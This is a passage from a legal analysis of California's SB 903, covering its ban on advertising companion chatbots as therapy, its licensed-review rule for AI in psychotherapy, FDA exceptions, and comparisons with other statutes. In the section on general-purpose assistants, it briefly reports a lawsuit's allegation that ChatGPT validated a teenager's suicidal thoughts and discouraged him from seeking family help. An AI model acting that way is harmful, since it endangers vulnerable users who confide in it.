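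The hospitals and doctors' argument that licensing law already prohibits psychotherapy by AI depended most on this last statement. Their reading of section 2052 was reasonable. But the Legislature had passed AB 489 because it doubted a very similar reading of the title statutes, and it resolved that doubt only for titles. In April 2026 the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) said AB 489 had made it "crystal clear" that the laws on falsely implying a licence apply to AI, but it did not claim the same for the laws on practising without one.

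### How the Board of Psychology reads the law

The California Board of Psychology's interpretation of AB 489, given in its *Legislative Advisory*, is broader than the law's text. The board says the law prohibits protected titles, "clinical terminology, or other representations" that could lead a consumer to believe an AI system is acting as a licensed psychologist. Section 4999.9 does not mention clinical terminology. Under the board's interpretation, "I can treat your anxiety" might be unlawful if the surrounding language was clinical enough. The board also treats the use of a protected title by AI as unlicensed practice, which makes the two kinds of protection harder to distinguish. An advisory does not bind a court, and a company could argue that the Legislature's narrower wording applies.

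Much of the advisory is about psychologists. They must identify AI-generated content, may not present it as their own judgment, and are responsible for checking any they use. In one passage, the board describes a violation as something done by a person or entity "regulated by the Board", a phrase that fits psychologists better than software companies. Elsewhere the board says that the law applies to any business and that its investigations may cover websites, advertising and chatbots.

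Most of the health boards had told the Legislature that they would handle complaints about AI much like other complaints about unlicensed activity. The Medical Board and three others expected their workload to increase, possibly significantly. It is unclear whether any board has yet acted against a chatbot company under AB 489. The character called "Psychologist" was still available when CalMatters described it in August 2026, seven months after the law took effect.

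## The ban on advertising chatbots as therapy

SB 903 would have forbidden any "individual, corporation, or entity" to advertise psychotherapy services, or "otherwise purport to offer" them, "when the services are provided through the use of companion chatbots". The ban, in section 4989.84(a) of the enrolled text reproduced by CalMatters, included "claiming the companion chatbot is a therapist or provides therapy". It would have made it unlawful for a companion chatbot to say "I am an AI therapist and have no licence", a statement that probably complies with AB 489.

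### The wording of the ban

The ban would have applied to practically anyone, because it covered any "individual, corporation, or entity." SB 243 binds companies that make companion chatbots available, and AB 489 binds those who develop or deploy an AI system. SB 903 would also have applied to people who do neither, such as an influencer paid to recommend a chatbot as therapy. It would have applied to licensed therapists too. Subdivision (a) had no exception for a chatbot under professional supervision, so a psychologist who checked every message still could not have advertised psychotherapy by companion chatbot.

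To "purport" to offer something is to claim to offer it, truthfully or not. The phrase therefore covers an app's name, its app store description and the greeting on its first screen, as well as paid advertisements. The wording does not require proof that a company charged for the service, meant to deceive anyone or actually deceived anyone.

It is less clear whether the ban would have covered words that the chatbot generates. AB 489 covers these by mentioning an AI system's "functionality" as well as its advertising. SB 903's ban does not mention functionality, and a chatbot is not a person or a company. Assembly privacy committee staff summarised the example as "the companion chatbot claiming it is a therapist", which would mean that the chatbot's own words could break the ban. The bill's wording better fits a claim that a company makes about its chatbot. A greeting written by the company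 would count on either reading, but a claim that the model generated midway through a role play might not.

"Psychotherapy services" are services to diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder. The bill's definition of psychotherapeutic communication, used in its other rules, is wider because it covers a disorder "or concern". A company could therefore have offered a chatbot for loneliness or exam nerves without purporting to offer psychotherapy services, as long as it did not call the chatbot a therapist. The Medical Board of California thought an earlier version of the definition was too broad because it included prescribing medication. That is a fair point about psychiatrists, but it makes little difference to chatbots because they cannot prescribe.

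The example in the second sentence is important because it seems to make the claim itself enough to violate the ban. It uses the everyday words "therapist" and "therapy", which the bill does not define. Without the example, the company behind a character called "Therapist" could argue that the character is entertainment and treats no disorder, so nobody is offering psychotherapy services. A defence lawyer could still point to the words "when the services are provided" and argue that the state must prove the chatbot was really providing psychotherapy. But that reading would excuse a chatbot that claims to be a therapist without providing psychotherapy, which the Legislature can hardly have meant.

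### What the ban would have added to AB 489

AB 489 applies when an AI system implies that it holds a licence or that a licensed human is giving the advice. SB 903 would have banned claims that a chatbot is a therapist or provides therapy, with no exception for chatbots that disclose that they are unlicensed software.

The ban would also have covered the word "therapist", where the protected titles leave a gap. The company behind the "Psychologist" character could no longer have avoided the law by renaming it "Therapist", although a name that doesn't suggest therapy, such as "Good Listener", might still have been allowed.

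The table covers the four test statements again, on the assumption that a companion chatbot makes each one to an adult in California and that the chatbot's company chose the words.

| Statement | Existing law | With SB 903 |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a licensed psychologist" | Clearly prohibited | Still prohibited, on an additional ground |
| "I am Dr Lee" | Arguable, and probably prohibited in a mental health app | No clear change |
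| "I am an AI therapist and have no licence" | Free under AB 489, on the most natural reading | Prohibited |
| "I can treat your anxiety" | Free under AB 489, arguable under the older practice statutes | Prohibited if "anxiety" means a disorder |

Naming a chatbot "Dr Lee" does not by itself advertise therapy, since most doctors are not therapists. But a promise in the app to treat depression would break the ban, whatever the chatbot was called.

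The claim "I can treat your anxiety" is harder to classify, because "anxiety" can mean a passing feeling or a diagnosable disorder. A company that offered "treatment" after asking users about their symptoms would struggle to argue that it meant only everyday nervousness. SB 903 would have let regulators act directly against such claims, without first showing that a statute about unlicensed persons applies to software.

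The ban was narrower than AB 489 in other ways. It covered only companion chatbots, while AB 489 covers every kind of AI system. For example, the Senate privacy committee's analysis cites a *Rolling Stone* report on social media videos in which AI avatars pose as medical experts. An avatar in a recorded video does not respond to anyone, so it cannot be a companion chatbot. The ban also covered only psychotherapy, so a chatbot posing as a nurse or a dermatologist would still have fallen under AB 489 instead. These limits would not have weakened existing protections, because SB 903 did not amend AB 489.

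### How the ban became narrower

Under the January version, by contrast, nobody could "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy or psychotherapy to the public in California unless a licensed professional conducted it. AI was only an example of how someone might do so, and it applied equally to unlicensed humans. Because the rule restricted providing therapy as well as advertising it, the January version would have largely settled the question AB 489 left open of whether a company may let software treat people if it claims no licence.

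| Version in 2026 | What the rule would have forbidden | Exceptions that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Providing, advertising or offering therapy or psychotherapy by any means | A licensed professional conducts it |
| 7 April | Providing, advertising or offering psychotherapy services by any means | A licensed professional conducts them |
| 8 June | Advertising or purporting to offer psychotherapy services through companion chatbots | Federally cleared or approved AI tools, within their approved use |
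| 2 July | The same, now with SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot | None for licensed professionals or cleared tools |
| 21 August | No change | No change |

The Senate passed the April version unanimously in May. Padilla replaced the rule on 8 June, eight days before the bill's first Assembly hearing. His amendments removed the word "provide" and limited the rule to companion chatbots. They also removed services to "improve" a mental health condition from the definition of psychotherapy services. That change helped the makers of wellness apps, many of whom promise improvement but avoid promising treatment.

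The June version was stricter in one respect, however. Earlier versions allowed anyone to advertise psychotherapy that a licensed professional conducted, whatever tools the professional used. The June version dropped this exception, so the ban would have applied even where a professional supervised the chatbot.

None of the committee analyses explains why Padilla narrowed the rule. The most likely reason is that hospitals and doctors had complained that it duplicated licensing law, since a rule about companion chatbots overlaps less with statutes about unlicensed people. If so, the change did not satisfy them. The Assembly privacy committee's July analysis, written after the amendment, still quotes them making the same complaint.

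### Whether the bill would have stopped chatbots from "providing" therapy

Some descriptions of the bill still used the word "providing" months after it was removed from this rule. A May press release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, says that the bill would prohibit AI algorithms from "providing or advertising" therapy, which was accurate for the April text. *What AI mental health support looks like as California sets new limits* (Vargas, 2026) described the bill in similar terms on 7 September, three months after the change. The Assembly's floor analysis and Newsom's veto message both describe a prohibition on using companion chatbots in "the provision of psychotherapy services".

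These are wrong as descriptions of subdivision (a). A company could have let its chatbot work through a treatment plan with a depressed user without breaking the advertising ban, as long as the company never claimed to offer psychotherapy or called the chatbot a therapist.

They are partly right as descriptions of the whole bill. Another provision would have let anyone who "provides or facilitates" psychotherapy services use AI only for administrative and supplementary tasks, subject to the separate rule on licensed review. The Assembly privacy committee had this provision added in July because the earlier wording implied that "entirely delegating psychotherapy to AI" was unrestricted. A regulator could have argued that a company whose chatbot treats depression is providing psychotherapy services and must follow these rules. The company could have replied that it provides conversation, not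 psychotherapy.

The bill would clearly have stopped companies from selling companion chatbots as therapy. It would have stopped chatbots from giving therapy that companies didn't advertise only if that regulator's argument had succeeded. The January text would have required a licensed professional in both cases.

### Testing the ban on real products

**A structured self-help app.** Whether the ban would have covered an app like Wysa depends on how it converses as well as on how its company describes it. Senate business committee staff described three designs:

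- guided apps, in which users choose from set responses
- semi-guided apps, in which users can also type but the chatbot cannot process the sentiment of what they write
- open-ended apps, which continue the conversation according to their understanding of what the user has said

A guided app hardly gives the "adaptive, human-like responses" that SB 243's definition requires, but an open-ended one may well do so. A company could therefore have advertised a menu of cognitive behavioural exercises as "therapy" without breaking the ban, but would have broken it by advertising a warm, talkative chatbot the same way. This difference is odd if the aim is to stop misleading claims about treatment, because both products make the same claim. It makes more sense if the main danger is that users form a relationship with the chatbot and trust it as they would a therapist.

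SB 903 also exempted self-help materials and educational resources available to the public, but only if they "do not purport to offer psychotherapy services". This exemption would have had almost no effect on the advertising ban, because the ban applied only to apps that claimed to offer such services, and those apps could not use the exemption. It would have mattered more for the bill's other rules.

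Vargas's report describes AI Powered Therapist, a platform for use between therapy sessions. It helps users work through worrying thoughts, including by interpreting stressful text messages. Its co-founder Stephanie Levitt, a licensed therapist, said that it was not meant to replace a therapist. If its AI meets the definition of a companion chatbot, the product's name would have been a problem under the ban, because it comes close to presenting the chatbot as a therapist. The company could answer that the name refers to a human therapist who uses AI, but it could not have relied on Levitt's licence, because the ban had no exception for one.

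The advertising ban depended on what a company claimed about its chatbot, not on how people used it. Padilla's press release cites a *Harvard Business Review* report that therapy and companionship are among the most popular uses of ChatGPT. Even so, the ban would not have applied to a company that described its assistant only as a tool for writing, research and everyday questions, however many people confided in it. Newsom objected that the definition of psychotherapy services would capture general-purpose AI systems, but that concern has little force against the advertising ban.

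The same limit excludes some of the most serious alleged harm. Assembly staff cited a pending lawsuit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. According to the complaint, ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. The staff's account does not suggest that anyone had offered him ChatGPT as therapy, so the ban would not have applied.

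SB 903's advertising ban would not have stopped a company from selling a chatbot as a wellness coach for sleep and stress, because such coaching does not claim to treat a disorder. The ban would have applied if the company advertised that the coach could cure depression, even if it called the service "coaching". The bill's exclusion for general wellness education and guidance would not have changed either result, because it applied only to the definition of psychotherapeutic communication, a term the advertising ban did not use.

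The obvious way to comply with the ban would therefore have been to relabel the chatbot, replacing "therapist" with "coach" and "treatment" with "support", and leave its conversations unchanged. This would still have helped consumers somewhat, since people searching for therapy would no longer find chatbots under that name. But it would not have made any chatbot safer for people already using it.

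The bill's remaining exemptions were narrower than their titles suggest. "Peer support" had to come from individuals with lived experience of mental health conditions or recovery, and "religious counseling" had to come from clergy or other religious leaders, so a chatbot could not have qualified by calling itself a peer or a pastor. The research exemption covered studies by academic and nonprofit institutions but not a company's own trials. Another exemption was for AI "used solely for training or simulation purposes", which would fit a chatbot that plays a patient for student therapists. The company behind a therapist character might have argued that it qualified because the character only simulates a therapist, but the word "solely" would have made that argument difficult wherever users came to the character for help.

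### Chatbots with federal clearance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear or approve software as a medical device. SB 903's review rule exempted AI that the FDA had cleared or approved for therapeutic conversation and that complied with federal health privacy law. Such a chatbot could have talked with patients without a licensed professional approving what it said. But subdivision (a) had no exemption for cleared products.

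If the FDA cleared a companion chatbot to treat depression, SB 903 would have let the company offer patients therapeutic conversations with it, but not advertise it as psychotherapy. Even an accurate statement of what the FDA had cleared the chatbot to do might have broken the ban, because the bill defines psychotherapy services to include treating depression. The company would have had to argue that its product was too clinical to count as a companion chatbot, or that the Legislature could not have meant to allow a treatment but forbid anyone to describe it.

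The drafting history suggests that applying the advertising ban to cleared and approved tools was an oversight. From 8 June to 2 July, the bill exempted these tools from all of its rules, including the advertising ban. The Assembly privacy committee had this exemption removed because it "swallows the specific exemption" for chatbots that communicate directly with patients. In explaining the change, the committee discussed the review rule and did not mention advertising.

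Few companies might have faced the problem at first. According to the Assembly analysis, Woebot's consumer app closed partly because of difficulties with the FDA's rules on marketing authorisation and competition from newer language models. Still, the omission would have weakened the incentive to seek clearance, because a company that had shown federal regulators that its chatbot worked would have been no freer to call it therapy than one that had tested nothing.

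### Objections to the ban

Most of the opponents' arguments were about clinicians' tools. The main objection to the advertising ban itself came from the hospitals and doctors, who called it duplicative and warned of "unintended consequences with existing licensure laws". They did not describe those consequences in the passages that the committees quoted, but one possible consequence was a new defense for companies accused under the older statutes. A company accused of advertising therapy by a menu-driven app could have cited SB 903 as evidence that the Legislature had considered advertisements for AI therapy and chosen to forbid only those for companion chatbots.

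This risk grew in June, when the rule became narrower. SB 243 states that its duties add to those under other laws. SB 903 preserved the licensing boards' other remedies but lacked an equally general statement. Adding one would probably have dealt with the problem. The hospitals and doctors had instead proposed deleting various provisions of section 4989.84.

Supporters gave two reasons for a further law. Joy Alafia, executive director of the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, said in the May press release that the bill would protect people from "being misled into believing AI chatbots are qualified mental health providers". AB 489 already addresses much of that problem by forbidding the most direct claims to be qualified. Padilla made an argument that supports the ban better. He said that therapy works because of human qualities such as empathy, lived experience, ethical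 judgment and trust, and that AI cannot replicate them. If he is right, a chatbot that claims to provide therapy misleads people even if it discloses that it is AI.

The evidence before the committees only partly supported him, because the small trials that Assembly staff cited found some benefit from structured programs. The word "therapy" may fairly describe a program that has reduced depression in a trial but mislead people about a character that nobody has tested. The ban would have treated the two alike if both were companion chatbots.

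The committee analyses record no free speech objection, although the ban was open to one. US courts let states forbid misleading advertising more readily than truthful advertising, and a company could have argued that "AI therapist, not licensed" is true. California could have answered that the word "therapist" implies training and judgement that software lacks, whatever disclaimer follows it. The state could also have cited the 2025 ruling that upheld its restrictions on the title "Dr" against a challenge by nurse practitioners. That ruling would have been of limited help, because it concerned a title that could make patients mistake a nurse for a physician. People are much less likely to make that kind of mistake about a chatbot when the same sentence identifies it as unlicensed software.

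## The requirement that a licensed professional review AI output

SB 903's other central rule would have limited what AI could do in psychotherapy, whether or not anyone advertised it. Section 4989.83(a) would have allowed anyone who "provides or facilitates" psychotherapy services to use AI only for administrative and supplementary support. Section 4989.84(b) listed five further acts, such as diagnosing a patient, that AI could perform only with "review and approval by a licensed professional".

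Until 21 August, the two sections contradicted each other, because one confined AI to tasks without psychotherapeutic communication and the other allowed such communication after review. Legislators then connected them by adding the words "Except as otherwise provided in Section 4989.84", which appear in the enrolled text that CalMatters reproduces.

### What counted as support

Administrative support meant tasks such as scheduling, billing, insurance claims and logistical messages without therapeutic advice. Supplementary support was closer to treatment and included keeping records and progress notes, analysing data to track a patient's progress, and finding referrals. It also included tools for documentation, workflow or the potentially broad category of "other functions that enhance clinical capacity", as long as the professional stayed responsible for all clinical decisions and communications.

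Of these supplementary tasks, the bill expressly required review only for data analysis. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences had suggested that Padilla consider requiring it for all of them, and its staff noted when analysing the July text that progress notes still did not need it. In practice, notes would often have needed review anyway, because they contain clinical judgements. If AI wrote that a patient met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, for example, it would be generating a diagnosis, which did need review. A note that only summarised what the patient had said would not have needed review.

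### The five acts that needed review

The review rule would have applied to any "individual, corporation, or entity" that used AI in connection with psychotherapy services or in triage or screening. It would therefore have covered an insurer that used AI to sort telephone callers by urgency, even if the insurer did not treat patients.

| What AI could do only with licensed review | Example |
|---|---|
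| Make therapeutic decisions | Software moves a patient with panic attacks from weekly to monthly sessions |
| Interact directly with patients in psychotherapeutic communication | A clinic's chatbot helps a depressed patient question the thought that she is worthless |
| Generate therapeutic recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans | A program reads an intake interview and drafts a diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder |
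| Detect emotions or mental states | A video tool labels a patient's voice as agitated |
| Perform triage or screening | An intake bot decides that a caller can wait three weeks |

Detecting emotions is the hardest of these to limit because the bill did not define "detect". The word most naturally describes software that produces a label, such as the video tool in the table. But a chatbot that responds sympathetically to "I can't stop crying" has also, in a sense, detected an emotion.

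The bill did not define "review and approval". It set no minimum time for a review and did not require the reviewer to have met the patient or to record any reasons. It did limit reviewers to 18 listed groups. Doctors qualified only if they spent a substantial part of their time on psychiatry, or if the patient reasonably believed that they did. Registered nurses generally needed a psychiatric qualification. Most emergency doctors therefore could not have approved an AI system's triage decision about a suicidal patient, although a social work intern could have. The January version also listed drug and alcohol counsellors, but the April version removed them, even though the bill's definition of psychotherapy services included treatment for substance use disorders.

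### Three uses that needed no review

On 21 August legislators added section 4989.84(e), which allowed AI to do three things without a professional's prior approval:

- recommend that someone who has expressed serious mental health concerns discuss their need for psychotherapy with a licensed professional
- give a standardised screening questionnaire, score it by the questionnaire's own rules, and send the answers and score to a licensed professional
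- schedule, confirm or cancel appointments, send reminders, and give practical information before a visit

Each permission had limits. The first applied only if the person had "articulated" the concern, so it did not clearly protect a bot that inferred distress from the person's tone. A questionnaire tool could not use the score to assess the person's condition or how urgently they needed care, and a scheduling tool could not carry out triage or hold a therapeutic conversation.

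The amendment looks like a response to the hospitals and doctors, who had told the Assembly privacy committee that the bill would limit tools that use AI to screen patients, schedule their visits and guide them to suitable care. It met only part of their objection. Without review, a hospital could have used AI to score questionnaires and book appointments, but not to decide where patients should go, which was the purpose the hospitals and doctors had described.

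### The exception for tools with federal clearance

The exception for therapeutic conversation would have applied only if the FDA had approved or cleared the tool "for that use" and the tool complied with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal health privacy law. The words "for that use" meant a company could not have relied on clearance for an insomnia program to offer conversations about trauma. None of the other four acts had such an exception.

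"Approved" and "cleared" have technical meanings. The FDA clears a device that is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, and approves the highest-risk devices after a fuller review of the evidence. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk usually goes through a third process, De Novo, in which the FDA grants a request to classify it. The whole-bill exemption that legislators deleted in July had covered tools that the FDA had "cleared, authorized, or approved". The remaining exception omitted "authorized", so it might not have covered a De Novo device, and the first generative therapy chatbot could well take that route. A court might have read the exception broadly enough to include such a device, but a company could not have counted on that.

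The privacy condition was also unclear for consumer apps. HIPAA mainly binds health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them, and often does not apply to apps sold directly to the public. The bill did not specify how an app not covered by HIPAA could comply with HIPAA.

Even a chatbot cleared by the FDA might have needed a licensed professional to review much of what it did. While talking with a patient, it might detect a mental state, such as growing hopelessness, or make a therapeutic recommendation, such as trying a different exercise. The exception covered neither. Because therapeutic conversation consists largely of such acts, the exception would have been almost useless if read literally. A regulator would probably have treated these acts as part of the use that the FDA had cleared, but the text did not provide for that.

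It is uncertain whether any product could have used the exception when the bill reached the governor. The FDA has cleared some apps that deliver structured treatment. One is Rejoyn, a 2024 smartphone program for adults who take medication for depression, but it does not hold open-ended conversations. The agency had not authorised any generative AI devices for mental health when one of its advisory committees met to discuss them in November 2025, and it is unclear whether it has done so since.

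The Senate's floor analyses of the final text describe this exception incorrectly. They refer to tools "approved or cleared with the FDA guidance for low-risk general wellness products", which mixes wording from two versions of the bill. Readers could conclude that an ordinary wellness app qualified for the exception, even though the FDA generally does not review low-risk wellness products.

### How bans became a requirement of review

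Earlier versions of SB 903 prohibited several of the five acts outright, even if a professional checked the result.

| Act | 21 January | 7 April | 8 June | 2 July and enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic decisions | Banned if "independent" | Banned if "independent" | Banned if "independent" | Allowed with review |
| Direct therapeutic communication | Banned unless the FDA had approved the product | Banned unless the tool was consistent with FDA guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical support software | Banned unless the FDA had approved the tool for that use | Allowed with review, or without it if the FDA had approved or cleared the tool for that use |
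| Recommendations and treatment plans | Allowed with review | Allowed with review; assessment results and diagnoses added | Allowed with review | Allowed with review |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | Banned | Banned | Banned | Allowed with review |
| Triage or screening | Not mentioned | Banned | Banned | Allowed with review |

In every version of the bill, the FDA exception for direct communication also required compliance with HIPAA. The limits in the January version applied only to licensed professionals. The April version extended them to companies and other organisations, and also covered triage.

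The largest change came on 2 July, when legislators moved the phrase "without review and approval" to the start of the list so that it applied to all five acts. Until then, it had applied only to recommendations, diagnoses and similar outputs. Legislators also deleted "independent" before "therapeutic decisions", which stopped a clinic from arguing that its software's decisions were not independent because a therapist was nominally in charge.

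The same amendments removed a provision, in the bill since 8 June, that had exempted federally cleared tools from all its requirements. The July text was therefore more permissive than the June one for clinics with staff to review AI output, and stricter for companies whose products had federal clearance. The amendments changed what the bill would have allowed, although the Assembly privacy committee called them "clarifying". For example, under the June text, a clinic could not have let AI rank its patients by urgency, even if a psychologist checked the ranking.

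### What earlier laws already required

AB 3030, California's 2024 disclaimer law, applies when a health facility, clinic, doctor's office or group practice uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The law doesn't require the disclaimer if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

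AB 3030 lets a clinic either have someone read an AI-generated message or label it. SB 903 would have required licensed review of therapeutic communication even if it was labelled. It would also have covered output that patients never see, such as a diagnosis in a file or a ranking on a waiting list. It would have applied to therapists who practise alone, whose offices AB 3030 does not clearly cover. But SB 903 would have applied only to mental health and substance use, while AB 3030 applies to every field of medicine.

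Under SB 1120, a 2024 law, health plans and insurers may not let an AI tool deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues involved may decide whether care is medically necessary.

SB 1120 is the closest Californian precedent for SB 903's review rule. It is stricter in one respect, because it requires a competent human to make the decision, whereas SB 903 would have let AI make it and anyone on the list of licensed professionals approve it. But SB 1120 is about coverage, and it lets insurers have AI approve requests. SB 903 would have applied to care itself, and to both favourable and unfavourable results. A professional would have had to approve an AI system's decision to see a patient today as well as a decision to make her wait.

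This difference could matter at a company like Kaiser, which is both an insurer and a provider. Sorting patients by urgency does not necessarily deny anyone coverage, so SB 1120 may not apply to it. SB 903 would have applied if the sorting tool was AI, but the union and Kaiser might have disagreed about whether it was.

In a 2025 advisory, the Attorney General warned that using AI to make decisions about patients' treatment "may violate" the state's ban on corporations practicing medicine. The Board of Psychology already expects psychologists to check any AI-generated content they use. SB 903 would have replaced these general warnings with a specific list of acts and applied it to every profession that provides psychotherapy and to the companies that employ members of those professions.

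The 2025 Illinois act was plainly the model for SB 903's January text. According to the copy that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences attached to its May analysis, the act bars licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. Professionals may let AI generate recommendations and treatment plans if they review and approve them.

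Illinois's act has no exception for tools with FDA clearance and does not mention triage. Its definition of therapeutic communication is wider than SB 903's final one and includes offering empathy in response to distress, wording that Padilla removed from SB 903 on 8 June. Illinois therapists therefore could not use a clinic's chatbot that only comforts patients, but in California the same chatbot might not have needed review if it did not try to treat anything.

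The enrolled SB 903 was more permissive than the Illinois act about AI under professional supervision, but it covered more of the people and tasks around therapy. The Illinois limits on these tasks bind only "licensed professionals", a term that excludes physicians, while SB 903's limits included psychiatrists and companies. Illinois went further outside the clinic because it kept the general rule that only a licensed professional may conduct therapy, which Padilla dropped from SB 903 in June.

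Nevada's 2025 law is stricter about supervised use than either. According to the board's summary, mental health providers there may use AI only for administrative tasks and must independently check the accuracy of any report or data the AI compiles.

### A hospital intake bot

Suppose a hospital in Sacramento uses an AI bot to give new patients the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. A patient called Maria scores 16 out of 27, which is in the moderately severe range. The bot then decides how soon she should be seen.

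| What the bot does | Licensed review under SB 903? |
|---|---|
| Asks the questions and adds up the score | No |
| Sends Maria's answers and score to a psychologist | No |
| Labels her depression "moderately severe" | Unclear |
| Ranks her above a patient who scored 8 | Yes |
| Books the appointment that the psychologist has chosen | No |

It is unclear whether the questionnaire exception allows the label, because two parts of the exception conflict. The bot may score the answers by the questionnaire's standard rules, which assign a severity level to each range of scores. But it may not use the score to "assess" or "evaluate" Maria's condition, and calling her depression moderately severe seems to do that. The hospital would have been safest sending only the number.

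Ranking patients by score is triage, even though it takes no clinical training. A licensed professional would have had to approve the ranking before the hospital acted on it. The bill did not forbid approving a whole list at once, so a psychologist might have spent a few seconds on each patient. Newsom objected that the bill required "routine screening determinations to receive direct approval," which is accurate for the ranking but not for the scoring before it.

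The last question on the PHQ-9 is about thoughts of death or self-harm. If Maria answers that she has them nearly every day, the hospital will want the bot to alert someone at once. Under SB 903, the bot could have sent her answers straight to a professional and recommended that she speak to one. But marking her case as urgent would have been an assessment of urgency, which needed approval first. The hospital could have avoided this problem by sending every completed questionnaire to a professional immediately, but the professional would then have had to identify the urgent cases.

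A hospital could also have avoided the review requirement by using a fixed-rule alarm kept separate from the bot. The bill defined AI as a system that can "infer" from its input how to generate outputs. A program that raises an alarm whenever the last answer is above zero arguably infers nothing and would not have been AI under the bill. SB 903 would thus have favoured fixed rules over a model that weighs all of Maria's answers together, regardless of which was better at finding patients in danger.

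### A clinic's chatbot between sessions

Suppose Daniel sees a therapist every two weeks for social anxiety, and his clinic gives him a generative chatbot to help him practise between appointments. Late one evening he writes that he is dreading a work party, and the chatbot helps him test his belief that everyone will stare at him. This is psychotherapeutic communication because it takes place in a professional setting and is meant to treat his disorder. AB 3030 allows the clinic to run the chatbot if it displays the AI disclaimer throughout the chat. SB 903 would have required a licensed professional to review and approve the communication if the tool had no FDA clearance.

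The bill did not explain how anyone could review a live conversation. The clinic might have tried several methods:

- **Approving each reply before Daniel sees it.** This clearly meets the requirement, but Daniel might have to wait until morning for an answer. The chatbot would have become a drafting tool for his therapist.
- **Approving a library of replies in advance.** This could work for a scripted bot like Woebot. A professional would have approved every sentence, though not the choice of which one to send to Daniel. It cannot work for a chatbot that writes new sentences.
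- **Watching several conversations live.** A professional could interrupt a bad exchange, but Daniel might already have read the reply that caused concern.
- **Reading transcripts the next day.** His therapist could correct bad advice at the next session. By then, however, the clinic would already have allowed the conversation without approval.
- **Approving the chatbot as a whole.** The therapist would test it, decide that it suited Daniel and set its limits, without approving any individual reply.

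The clinic's best argument that a professional may approve the chatbot as a whole comes from section 4989.84(e), which lists things that AI may do without "prior review and approval" of "the use of artificial intelligence". This wording suggests that the professional reviews the use of a tool rather than each output. On that reading, a therapist's decision to give Daniel the chatbot could satisfy the requirement.

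The rest of the bill makes it more likely that a professional had to approve each reply, diagnosis or ranking before it took effect. If one approval could cover every later output, a hospital could have had a psychologist approve its intake bot once and then let it rank patients indefinitely. The bill would have had little need for a detailed exception for scoring questionnaires, and the exception for FDA-cleared chatbots would have had much less effect, since any clinic could have approved an uncleared one. The word "prior" in section 4989.84(e) also supports this reading and makes it difficult to count reading transcripts the next day as review.

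If a licensed professional had to review each response before the patient saw it, SB 903 would have effectively prohibited live generative therapy in clinics unless the FDA had cleared the tool. The licensing boards could have adopted regulations to clarify what counted as review, but until they did, a clinic offering such therapy with an uncleared tool would have risked violating the law.

Review is much easier when the AI's output goes to a therapist before it reaches the patient. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences reported a complaint about a therapist who used AI to guide interactions with a client during a session. Under SB 903, the AI's suggestions would have been therapeutic recommendations, and the therapist could have reviewed each one by deciding whether to use it. The client might still have objected, but the bill required consent only for recording and transcription.

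The board had also asked Padilla to consider explicitly allowing skill-building apps alongside professional treatment. These apps offer exercises that reinforce what a client has learned in therapy. The board's staff thought the July text did not deal with them, unless the exemption for publicly available self-help materials covered them. The August amendments did not mention them. Daniel's clinic would have struggled to use the self-help exemption for a chatbot available only to its patients, but a company could have offered the public an app with the same exercises and argued that it was self-help. The rule would therefore probably have been strictest where a therapist already knew the patient.

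### General assistants outside a clinic

It was less certain whether the review rule would have applied when someone at home asked ChatGPT for help with depression. The limit on direct psychotherapeutic communication probably would not have applied, because the bill defined that term as an interaction "in a clinical or professional setting", and a private chat with a general assistant is hard to describe that way.

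The other four acts had no such limit and applied wherever someone used AI in connection with psychotherapy services or triage. The definition of psychotherapy services included the words "provided to diagnose or treat" and did not require a clinic, a therapist or a payment. If an AI assistant told a user that her symptoms fitted major depression, a regulator could have argued that the assistant had generated a diagnosis without review.

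The company's best reply would have been that "provided to" refers to the purpose of the service, and that it does not provide its general assistant to diagnose anyone. This is the more natural reading, and it would have kept most general-purpose systems outside the rule. It would not have helped a company that built a mode for working through depression, even if the company called the mode something else.

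Triage was a greater risk for general assistants. The bill defined it as assessing a person's symptoms "for the purpose of" determining how urgently they need psychotherapy services. A user might describe weeks of sleeplessness and ask whether she needs to see a therapist soon or can wait until after her exams. Even if the company didn't design the assistant for triage, it would be assessing urgency by answering her. The bill would have allowed the assistant to recommend that she talk to a licensed professional if she had expressed serious concerns, but that permission didn't cover telling her that she could safely wait a month.

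Newsom's objection that the bill would capture general-purpose systems therefore had some force here, because it was unclear whether the text had that effect. The uncertainty would have caused problems for companies, since none could have a licensed professional approve each relevant answer to millions of users. If the rule had applied, a company would in practice have had to stop its assistant from giving such answers. Limiting all five acts to clinical and professional settings, as the bill already did for direct communication, would have removed most of the doubt. It would also have given companies that offer AI therapy directly to the public an argument that the review rule did not apply to them.

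SB 903 would have covered ChatGPT when a therapist used it for work. For example, a psychologist who asked it to draft a patient's treatment plan would have been using AI in connection with psychotherapy services, and could have complied by checking and approving the draft before using it.

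## The evidence and arguments about human review

The requirement of licensed review assumed that psychotherapy is safer when a professional checks what AI produces. The sponsors' letters and Padilla's statements make the case in pieces, which add up to an argument with three premises:

1. Psychotherapy needs clinical judgement, and AI does not have it.
2. AI therefore fails in dangerous cases, such as a patient in crisis.
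3. A licensed professional who reviews AI output will catch those failures in time.

The Senate business and privacy committees and the Assembly privacy committee cited research relevant to the first two premises, but none that tested the third, on which the review rule depended most.

### Whether therapy needs a clinician's judgement

Padilla's fact sheet, which the California Board of Behavioral Sciences quotes, claims that a skilled therapist has training, judgement and human instincts that AI cannot replicate. It also claims that AI does not carry a licensed professional's legal and ethical duties.

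The claim about responsibility is correct, because no licensing board can discipline a chatbot, however good the software becomes. But the claim supports a narrower rule than the one in SB 903. A law can make a therapist responsible for an AI tool without requiring her to approve each output. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce asked for roughly that when they told the Senate privacy committee that AI should be allowed to support care wherever a licensed professional remains "the ultimate decision-maker".

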